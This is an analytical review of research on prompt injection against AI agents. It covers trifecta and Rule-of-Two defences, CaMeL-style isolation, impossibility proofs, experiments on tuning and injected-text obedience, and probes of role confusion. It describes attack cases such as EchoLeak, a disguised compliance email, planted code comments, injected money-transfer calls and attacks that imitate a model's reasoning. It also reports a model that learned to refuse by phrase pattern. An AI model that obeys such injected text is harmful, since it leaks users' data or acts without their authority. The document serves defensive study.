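Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Maria's assistant has all three. It can open her mailbox, which holds the data to steal; it processes whatever Dana sends, which lets Dana give it instructions; and it can send email, which lets it pass the data on. Removing any one of these properties would prevent the theft.

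An agent can have the third property even without a tool for sending data. Stolen text can leave in the web address of an image the agent loads or in a link the user clicks. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had all three properties by itself. It let agents read public issue reports (which anyone can file), open private code, and propose public changes. Lecture slides from UT Austin mention another case, EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

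Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is good evidence for the deployment argument, because the theft stopped when developers changed the software around the model, whether or not the model could still be fooled.

Attempts to stop attacks by detecting them have a worse record. Willison complains that companies sell filters claimed to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study described in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against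 most of them, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12.

### Two properties out of three

The trifecta covers only theft, but an injected agent can also delete files or spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third property. It recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
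- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state (for example, by deleting a file) or communicates externally.

The rule leaves three options for Maria's assistant. It could process only emails from people she trusts, but then it couldn't summarise a message from a new customer. It could work without access to her private data, but then it would be nearly useless for managing her mailbox. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients or after Maria has checked the draft. The third option keeps the assistant mostly useful, but Maria has to do some of the work.

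Willison liked the rule but soon objected, in a comment on his own post, that it treats the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with no private data can still do harm. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary web addresses. A hostile page might direct it to flood somebody else's website with junk. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, made a similar criticism at a 2026 conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he said research had already shown attacks working with only two properties, although the article doesn't name any studies.

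Some of this disagreement is about definitions. If the files that an agent can delete count as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and Meta's rule forbids it to work unsupervised. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences, and lists spam and misinformation among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Agents with only two of the properties aren't always safe, as the criticism points out, but this doesn't make the rule useless.

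Fogel's other examples are a bigger problem for the deployment argument. In some attacks, the list of commands the agent could run without asking permission already included the ones the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. A control outside the model helps only if it forbids the harmful action and can't be rewritten by the agent.

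### How CaMeL handles an email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further with CaMeL, a system they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using two models and letting only one process untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a task much like the following. Maria asks her assistant to find Bob's address in the last email she received, which came from Dana, and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

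1. A privileged model receives Maria's request but never the email. It writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email, so it treats the address as untrusted. Before sending anything, it checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on Maria's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

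Suppose Dana's email also contains an instruction to forward Maria's whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives this instruction, and the quarantined model can't forward anything. CaMeL settles what to do before any model processes the email, so it in effect performs the missing step of a parameterised query outside the model.

The fourth step fixes a flaw in Willison's original design. Dana can't change the plan, but her email might cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address instead of Bob's, and the original design would then send the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the address came from, so it doesn't have to determine whether Dana's email is malicious.

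This protection requires somebody to write and maintain the policies, and Maria to answer the questions. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both burdens and say that prompt injection isn't fully solved. Willison worries that people who must approve every action will start approving without reading. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

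Such defenses can greatly reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *SPA* (2026) describes a later system that also plans before it processes untrusted text. On AgentDojo, at most 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded without a check on data flow, and none of 949 succeeded with it. But the check reduced the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent. It stopped about half of all attempts, usually because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input, as with Bob's address. Planning first seems to have provided most of the protection, since the check stopped only the four attacks that had still succeeded.

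Other designs may reduce this drawback. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts how often an agent needs a person's approval. An agent that tracks where its data came from and uses this when planning needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than a simple agent. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports almost no successful attacks and slightly better task performance than an undefended agent. Such low attack rates are open to some doubt until independent attackers have tried to adapt their attacks to the system, given what happened to the 12 earlier defences.

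### Can any reader be deceived?

People fall for lies too, and employers don't expect staff who can never be fooled. In its December 2025 post about its browser agent, OpenAI compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, which manipulate people into giving away money, information or access. It says that prompt injection, like these, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison with a customer-service worker who can give refunds, which some customers will lie to get. The company gives the worker rules, but its software also caps the size of refunds, which limits how much the company can lose to a lie. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position. In ChatGPT, for instance, a system called Safe Url is designed to detect when information from a conversation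 is about to go to a third party, and it either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

In 2025, researchers reported an attack to OpenAI that used an email disguised as a routine follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time. Such an email is hard to filter out because its wording doesn't reveal that the meeting never happened or that the compliance system is fake.

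In a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan discuss why people resist many of these tricks. A drive-through worker will refuse a customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. People know by instinct what is normal and which mistakes would be hard to undo. They also remember who has cheated them before, and their employers teach them procedures and when to call a manager. If something feels wrong, they stop and reconsider.

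On this account, models lack most of these defences. They don't gain experience from repeated dealings with the same people. A chatbot asked whether a worker should hand over the cash will say no, but it may not be able to tell whether it's running a restaurant or answering a hypothetical question. Developers also train models to give an answer and please the user, although the safe response may be to ask the boss. Training concentrates on ordinary cases rather than the unusual ones that attackers look for.

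People's defences also fail. Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. For the drive-through, they advise giving up some flexibility by training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager.

The comparison fits some injections better than others. Dana's request for a rhyming summary doesn't contain a lie. A human assistant could summarise her email without writing a poem, just by remembering who gave them the job. A model that writes the poem has failed at something people find easy, so human gullibility can't explain it. But OpenAI reports that simple planted commands became less effective as models improved, and that attackers responded by adding social engineering. The comparison therefore explains the attacks that still work better than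 it explains why injection worked in the first place.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, since people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its agent. The objection has some force, because OpenAI tells users to limit what an agent can access and to review its actions carefully before confirming them. But refund limits and Safe Url are controls the company has to provide itself.

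### What the impossibility proofs prove

If every set of safeguards has some prompt that can defeat it, developers should plan for the safeguards to fail. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) claims to have proved that such a prompt always exists. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. When a journal published the paper in 2026, NIST announced that no AI system's safeguards can hold against every possible prompt.

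The paper is mainly about jailbreaking. It assumes that a policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The safeguard is a checker that accepts only statements whose proofs it can verify.

For a prompt x and a number n, the proof considers the statement

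T(x) = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. With infinitely many unacceptable prompts, T(x) must be true for some of them. Now imagine a program that searches through all these prompts and all possible proofs until the checker verifies T(x) for some x, and then outputs that x. The program's length is

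length ≈ c + log₂ n,

where c is the length of its fixed part and log₂ n is the space needed to write down n. If c is 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. It would be outputting a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify T(x) for any prompt, even though it's true for some.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that rejects every prompt is useless, but no attack gets past it. The theorem applies to this filter too, so it can't imply that every filter lets some attack through.

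Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones would be a finite set of rules. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out more generally that exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. Vassilev argues that nobody has the resources to search so many prompts. He's right, since a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10^530 prompts of just 100 tokens. But this only makes exhaustive search impractical, and a defender might not need to check every prompt separately.

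Other proofs support narrower conclusions more firmly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run. It proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and also allow every program without it. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, much as SPA's check gained security by rejecting useful plans.

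*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can't always distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. Roughly, an attacker can disguise a request so that the model has enough computation to uncover it but the filter doesn't. The proof constructs a particular model for which this works, so it doesn't show that every commercial model has the problem.

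Even if a successful prompt certainly exists, somebody still has to find it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with independent probability p, then

expected cost of the first success = c / p.

If each attempt costs one cent and has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker would spend about $10 on average to break a system. If the chance is one in a billion, the average rises to $10 million. A successful prompt exists for both systems, but only the first is easy to attack. Real attackers don't guess at random, though, and once one finds a working prompt, others can reuse it cheaply.

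Vassilev accepts this distinction. He points out that his proof doesn't tell attackers how to construct an attack, and he wants defenders to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends constantly searching for attacks, updating the safeguards, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. OpenAI likewise hopes to keep raising the cost of attacking its browser agent.

He goes too far, however, when he tells NIST that some prompt could defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. If Maria's assistant can't send anything out, no wording in Dana's email can make it do so. The best reason to prefer removing a capability to adding a filter is that removal doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

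### What isolation leaves in place

People who blame the model can accept all of this and still say that the model is confused. In CaMeL, the quarantined model may follow instructions in Dana's email as readily as before. If Dana gets it to return her address instead of Bob's, and Maria trusts Dana's address, the policy lets the reminder go to the wrong person. If Maria asks for a summary, Dana may be able to influence its content, and Maria might then act on false information, which would carry the attack into the outside world without a tool.

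*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) acknowledges this problem in a similar design. An attacker could make the quarantined agent pass on irrelevant information to mislead the privileged one. The paper considers this arguably distinct from prompt injection. But if the quarantined model gives a misleading answer because Dana told it to, it has obeyed a source with no authority over it, which is the original failure.

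Changing the model can also reduce the harm. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a deployment defence that compares an agent's actions with a plan based on the user's request alone. In recorded runs of an older agent, 45.7 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence, and the audit stopped about 93 percent of those. But in a pilot with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent received 20 injections and followed none. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent, and the attack wasn't designed for this model. Even so, changing the model made a large difference without any change to its tools. OpenAI similarly says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the agent's training causes it to refuse.

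Isolation also does little about memorisation, because a model without access to tools or email can still reproduce its training data.

Even Meta presents its rule as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections. It expects that some of the most popular uses of agents won't fit the rule, such as tasks that run in the background with nobody available to approve each step. Restricting agents for those uses removes much of what people want from them, so developers still have a reason to fix the model.

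## Does instruction tuning raise or lower obedience to injected text?

If instruction tuning makes models exploitable, a tuned model should obey injected text more often than its base model. Three studies compared base and tuned models and got different results. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) found that tuning changed the success rate of attacks little or reduced it slightly. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning cut the rate by more than half. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning raised it, in one case from 14 to 90 percent.

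These are the results for the eight matched pairs, as the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the injection arrived as text:

| Study | What counted as success | Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munir and colleagues | Writing insecure code | DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| Munir and colleagues | Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| Munir and colleagues | Writing insecure code | Granite 4.0 (3B) | 92.3 | 84.1 |
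| Wen and colleagues | Abandoning an assigned role | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calling an injected function | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5 | 26.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calling an injected function | Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 69.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calling an injected function | InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3 | 90.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Calling an injected function | InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0 | 57.1 |

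Each group had to choose what would count as obedience in a base model, and their very different choices probably explain most of the disagreement.

### Finishing a comment in code

Programmers often copy code from forums and shared libraries, and the comments in that code can contain a stranger's instructions. Munir and colleagues wrote 700 unfinished pieces of website code, each with a comment containing an instruction to do something insecure, such as run a system command supplied by a visitor. Ten open models with 3 to 13 billion weights completed the code. A completion counted as vulnerable if any of five automatic detectors found a weakness of at least medium severity.

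Depending on the model, 77.4 to 92.3 percent of completions on the attack items were vulnerable, compared with 1.7 to 5.1 percent on ordinary coding tasks. But the attack items were all website code in which a visitor's input reaches something sensitive, such as a database, whereas most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to write a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40 percent of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios had weaknesses without any attacker. The models might therefore have written many vulnerabilities in the same website code even with a harmless comment.

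The experiment doesn't show how much of the insecure code the comments caused. To find out, researchers would have to run each item twice, changing only the comment, and check for the specific weakness requested in the comment. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

The comparison between base and tuned models doesn't have this problem, because all the models completed the same 700 items. The four base models averaged 86.5 percent and the six tuned models 84.5 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 9.5 percentage points, which rules out a gap of 10 points, the margin the researchers had chosen in advance, but not a gap of 5. The matched pairs are better evidence, since the two models in each pair share their pretraining. In the three pairs, tuning lowered the rate by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points. Munir and colleagues conclude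 that the behaviour already exists after pretraining and that tuning isn't necessary for it, though they don't claim to know which stage produces it.

That conclusion is fair, but the behaviour isn't quite disobedience, because the user had authorised the models to carry out the comments. The prompt told each model to complete every part of the code marked with a certain kind of comment, much as if Maria had told her assistant to do whatever Dana's email asks. A model that perfectly checked who has authority could still write the insecure code, unless it objected to the insecurity itself.

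Base models can also be expected to write this code because programmers often write a comment and then the code it describes, so code that matches the comment is the most likely continuation. With base models already near 90 percent, tuning had little room to raise the rate. The results show that pretraining is enough to make a model act on a planted comment, but they provide little evidence about whether tuning makes models more obedient to instructions from strangers.

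### Staying in a role

Wen and colleagues told the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-4B to act as a customer-service agent for an invented company and answer only questions about its products. They then sent both models attacks. Some were blunt commands to ignore the instructions, and others placed new instructions inside a plausible story. An attack succeeded if the model left its role and did what the attacker asked. With the same prompts and formatting, attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time against the base model and 28 percent against the tuned model.

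It makes sense that tuning helps models resist injected text. A base model stays in its role only because it tends to continue text consistently, and a transcript in which the agent obeys the injected text may be as plausible as one in which it refuses. Post-training often includes training on such conflicts, as when OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source.

However, the attacks came in the user's own message. A model can learn to put a company's rules above a customer's wishes without learning that an email has no authority. Maria's assistant could refuse to discuss anything except her mailbox and still follow Dana's instructions.

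Wen and colleagues also tested the tuned model on injections inside retrieved text. It complied with 25 percent of 600 injections in simulated knowledge-base entries, but with 44 of 60 (73 percent) in text that looked like support tickets. That 48-point difference is larger than the 37-point difference between the base and tuned models, so a comparison on one set of prompts may not hold on another. Wen and colleagues draw no general conclusion about indirect injection, and they compared base and tuned models only on attacks in the user's message, using a single pair of models.

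A simple classifier also separated the attacks from ordinary queries perfectly using first-layer vectors, in both the base model and the tuned one. Attacks often contain distinctive wording, so this is a fairly easy task. Still, the result suggests that both models have the information to recognise an attack, and that tuning changed how the model responds to it. The result doesn't show which layers determine whether the model complies.

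### Calling a function

Zhang and colleagues' test is the closest of the three to Dana's email. A user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three factual questions about it. The document, which might be an email or a CV, also contains a command to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money. The attack succeeds if the model produces a working call to that tool, even with the wrong details. The user hasn't authorised anything in the document, so a model that makes the call has obeyed injected text.

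Tuning raised the success rate in all four pairs, as the instruction-tuning argument predicts. This also fits *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, in which tuned models responded more strongly to reserved markers. The increase was 76 points for the smaller InternVL model but only 7 for the larger one. All the percentages are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that each model faced 42 cases and that the larger InternVL's increase comes from three of them.

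The low rates for base models are hard to interpret. A tool call has to follow an exact format, and post-training is where models normally learn to use tools. A base model might continue the document with a sentence about transferring the money, which would count as a failed attack. It might also be unable to call a tool reliably for anybody, including the user. Researchers could separate these possibilities by calculating

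relative obedience = P(call | the document asks for it) / P(call | the user asks for it).

Suppose that a base model calls a tool 10 percent of the time when the request comes from the user and 5 percent when it comes from a document, so its relative obedience is 0.5. After tuning, the rates are 95 percent and 38 percent, and its relative obedience is 0.4. Tuning has made attacks almost eight times as successful, even though the model has become slightly better at distinguishing the user from the document. Zhang and colleagues count only the calls requested in the document, so their results could reflect greater obedience to injected text, greater skill with tools, or both.

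Either way, Maria is in more danger from the tuned model, because it sends more of the emails that Dana asks for. But if the increase comes from skill, developers can't remove it from the training without also making the assistant worse at its job. They would have to teach the model when not to use the skill.

The larger InternVL base model, which had no post-training, made the injected call in half the cases. This is only one model, but it shows that tuning isn't necessary for this kind of obedience either.

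### The same words as text and as an image

Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons to test whether models learn to obey text more than images. Many current models accept both, but developers teach them to follow instructions almost entirely through text, while images mostly appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. If this difference in training shapes what models obey, tuning should make them obey a written command much more often when it arrives as text than as a picture of the same words.

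That is roughly what happened. When the document was an image, the success rate rose from 0 to 11.9 percent in one Qwen pair and from 0 to 4.8 percent in the other. It stayed at zero for the smaller InternVL model and rose from 2.4 to 4.8 percent for the larger one. These increases were all smaller than those for text.

Poor reading of images doesn't seem to be the main reason models favor text instructions, at least in stronger models. In a separate test, six tuned models almost always followed a single harmless instruction, whether it came as text or as an image. When the text and the image gave conflicting instructions, such as to write about a cat or a dog, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image.

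In the most informative experiment, researchers trained three open models to answer 12,379 harmless instructions presented as images. None of the examples contained an attack. After this training, injections delivered as images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often on every model.

This is the best evidence so far that training a model to be helpful can make it more obedient to strangers as a side effect. Every training image held only an instruction the model was supposed to follow, so the training never rewarded the model for checking who had given it. The argument about instruction tuning is the same, applied to text.

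Zhang and colleagues call the comparison of base and tuned models correlational because the tuned models went through full post-training, not just instruction tuning. Some base models already obeyed text more than images, so tuning may widen this gap without creating it. The image experiment also lacks a control group trained on the same instructions in text form, and the researchers didn't measure how the training affected injections delivered as text. If ordinary text training had raised the success rate of image injections by the same amount, the cause would be a general increase in instruction following that had little to do with images.

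Developers can use the gap as a defence by having software turn every email or web page into an image before the model processes it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on banking tasks with a pool of attacks from human experts and automated attackers. The share of cases in which at least one attack worked fell from 83.3 to 31.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 97.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Training agents to work from screenshots may also unintentionally weaken this protection.

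### Training for helpfulness and training for resistance

Developers of "tuned" models had different aims. Some only wanted the model to carry out requests, while others also trained it to resist attacks. These two kinds of training can have opposite effects on whether a model obeys injected text.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* They gave open models prompts with worked examples of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a stereotype, and tested whether the models would continue in the same way. Instruction-tuned models tended to be more susceptible, but further safety training helped protect them. This was closer to jailbreaking than to injection, because the bad examples were in the main prompt, not hidden in a document the model was supposed to process. The attack also relied on models continuing a pattern, which base models can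 do too.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, came closer to Maria's problem. Eight tuned models had to answer a user's question from search results into which the researchers had inserted a second question. The prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the results. One of their measures was

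discrimination = correct answers to the user's question / (correct answers to the user's question + correct answers to the injected question).

A model that answers 600 of the users' questions and 200 of the injected ones scores 0.75.

Skill at following instructions was a poor predictor of resistance to injection. Zephyr-7B and Claude 2 scored 90.6 and 91.4 percent on AlpacaEval, a general test of that skill, but Zephyr was the least resistant of the eight models and Claude 2 was among the most resistant. Li and colleagues suggested that some models had been "overly tuned" to follow any instruction in the prompt. However, they had no base models to compare, and one of their results suggests another explanation. The less resistant models did worst when the injected question came at the end of the search results, just before the answer. Li and colleagues thought these models might be focusing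 on the last part of the prompt and completing the text, as they learned to do in pretraining.

Models in current use differ even more. Zhang and colleagues tried seven fixed attacks, delivered as text injections, on ten tuned models. On the document test, the attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 5.4 percent of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, but in every case on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Even the most resistant models sometimes failed against the stronger pool of attacks on the banking tasks, which succeeded in 14.3 percent of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0 percent on GPT-5.5.

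These models differ in size and in other ways, and the companies don't publish enough about their training to show which part of it made the difference. *SecOPD* gives a cleaner example. The model that Peng and colleagues started with was already tuned, but it obeyed almost every injection in an adaptive attack. After further training, it resisted most of them, so the content of the tuning matters much more than whether a model has had any.

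This helps reconcile the three 2026 studies. Post-training makes a model better at using tools, so an injected command can make it do more. It can also teach a model to keep to an assigned role, which helps it resist user messages meant to override that role. Neither kind of training matters much when the user has already asked the model to do what the comments say.

### An experiment that would decide it

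None of these studies took one base model and changed only how the tuning data treat instructions inside documents. Such an experiment would test the instruction-tuning argument directly. Researchers could train three copies of the model on the same requests, each accompanied by a document:

- In copy A, the documents contain no instructions, as in most ordinary tuning data.
- In copy B, the documents contain instructions, and the good responses mention them where relevant but don't carry them out.
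- In copy C, the documents are the same as in copy B, but the responses carry out the instructions.

They would keep the number of examples, their length and the training settings as similar as possible. They would then measure relative obedience, r, for each copy and for the untrained base model, and calculate

effect of ordinary tuning = r(A) − r(base),

effect of leaving out the difficult examples = r(A) − r(B).

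If the first number is large, ordinary tuning by itself makes models more obedient to injected text. If it is near zero and the second is large, the weakness already exists after pretraining, and developers' mistake is failing to train it away. If both are near zero, the training-data part of the instruction-tuning argument is wrong, and the cause probably lies in pretraining or the architecture. Copy C would show whether the data can change obedience at all, which would help researchers interpret a small difference between A and B.

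Relative obedience means little if the base model almost never makes a correct tool call, so researchers could put the same few examples of users asking for tool calls in every copy's context. They should also choose a base model with public pretraining data, so that they can check the data for conversations with chatbots. Recent web text contains many of these, so a model that has only been pretrained may already have learned something about answering requests.

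The test injections should differ from those in training and include adaptive attacks, since copy B might learn to ignore only the kinds of commands it was trained on. Researchers would also have to check that B still follows a document's instructions when the user asks it to. B may instead have learned to ignore every command in a document, which would make it useless to Maria when she wants her assistant to do what Dana's email says.

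## Do models misjudge who is speaking, or know and comply?

Suppose Maria's assistant obeys a line in Dana's email and writes its summary in rhyme. The model may have treated the line as Maria's own request, which would be a failure of perception. Or it may have correctly treated the line as part of an email and carried it out anyway, which would be a failure of obedience. Maria gets the same poem either way, so counting successful attacks can't tell us which happened. The overall rate mixes the two:

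P(obey) = P(taken as Maria's) × P(obey | taken as Maria's) + P(taken as email) × P(obey | taken as email).

For example, suppose one model mistakes 40 percent of injections for requests from Maria. It obeys 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, or about 39 percent overall. A second model attributes every injection correctly but still obeys 39 percent of them. If developers marked sources more clearly and halved the misattributions, the first model's rate would fall to about 21 percent. The second model's rate wouldn't change, because it already knows where the injections come from. It needs training in what it may do with text from an email.

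### Measuring which role a model assigns

Ye and colleagues argue that models fail at perception. They call the failure role confusion: text that sounds like a trusted role gets that role's authority. To measure it they use probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about a token from one of the model's internal vectors. For a token with vector h, the probe gives each role r the probability

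P(r | h) = exp(w(r) · h + b(r)) / Σ exp(w(k) · h + b(k)),

where the sum runs over all the roles k. Training sets the probe's own numbers, w and b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and put a copy of each under every role marker: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A passage's topic and style therefore don't help the probe guess the marker. They also used filler text to even out the positions and excluded the vectors of the marker tokens. These controls leave the probe to learn only how a marker changes the vectors of the text after it. Ordinary chat logs would be poor training data because user messages tend to contain questions, so the probe might learn to recognise questions.

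In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, the probe scored the model's reasoning 85 percent as reasoning with the correct markers and 83 percent with all markers removed. With the entire conversation inside one user message, the reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. The style of the text was enough to produce the same score, even though the probe had learned only from markers.

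That was a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output, which is roughly the situation of a command in Dana's email. These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | User score with user marker | User score with tool marker | Tool score with tool marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
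| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Changing the marker lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points.

The scores also predict behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send private data to a stranger. The command was always the same, but Ye and colleagues varied the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the trials with the lowest user scores and 70 percent of those with the highest.

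Some versions claimed to come from the user, but after adjusting for the claimed source, a rise of 10 points in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This correlation doesn't prove that misattribution caused the obedience, because the surrounding text might have made the command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues also built a diagnostic attack that imitates the style of a model's own reasoning, and it usually failed when they reworded the same argument in a plainer style.

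### What a high user score leaves open

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents style and markers as the same internal feature, and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict. The probe scores don't quite establish this, because a model could encode the marker somewhere that the probe gives little weight.

Suppose two directions in the model's vectors matter, A and B. A user marker moves neutral text by +1 along both, and a tool marker moves it by −1 along both. Text that sounds like a user moves by +5 along A and doesn't move along B. A probe trained on neutral text would add A and B, since both help it identify the marker. For a sentence that sounds like a user but has a tool marker, A is 5 − 1 = 4 and B is −1. The sum is 3, so the probe classifies the sentence as user text. But B still correctly indicates a tool marker, and later layers could use it.

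Researchers could look for something like B by training a probe on text in which style and marker vary independently. Ye and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that it predicts which attacks succeed. This is good evidence that the model uses something like A, but it doesn't show that the model lacks B.

Other experiments suggest that markers still influence models considerably. Most of the models that Zhan and colleagues tested can't have been ignoring markers, since changing only how a forged marker was encoded made a large difference to them. But Ye and colleagues tested different models and changed the label on an existing message, whereas Zhan and colleagues' forged markers opened a new one. Together, the results suggest that a marker matters but that style can often outweigh it.

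### Shortcuts that models learn in place of roles

Training a model to resist prompt injection may not teach it much about roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on examples meant to make it rank instructions by source. They then gave it a system message with a restriction, such as a ban on specific investment advice, and a user request that broke it. Either the user's message or the system message also included a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints.

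The developer has the authority to lift the restriction, but the user does not. The trained model refused 99.8 percent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message. Before training, it refused 100 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. The training therefore made the model less sensitive to who was speaking. It seems to have learned to refuse whenever that kind of sentence appeared.

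A system message that sets a restriction and then cancels it is confusing, so a refusal isn't clearly wrong. But the result shows a problem with the usual tests, which put attacks only in the less trusted message. A model can pass them by recognising typical attack phrases without checking the source. Ye and colleagues worry that such a model will also treat legitimate requests as suspicious when they resemble attacks.

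Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so it couldn't memorise any. In each example, the user's text could be read as either material for the developer's task or a separate request. For instance, the system message might ask the model to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

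After this training, the model resisted 33 to 90 percent of attacks in four test sets, up from 0 to 10 percent. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as the instruction, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this and raised resistance to between 72 and 96 percent.

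The improved model turned out to rely on position. Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message. On one type of attack, accuracy fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction lowered accuracy much less. To rule out an effect of the sentences' meaning, the researchers tried meaningless filler tokens and, separately, changed only the position numbers the model receives. Both had a similar effect. The model apparently gave special authority to the text nearest the beginning and treated everything later as roughly equal.

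Ye and colleagues found a matching pattern inside gpt-oss-20b. Unmarked text at the start of the context scored nearly 100 percent as system text, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5 percent. This might help explain why system prompts tend to lose influence as they get longer.

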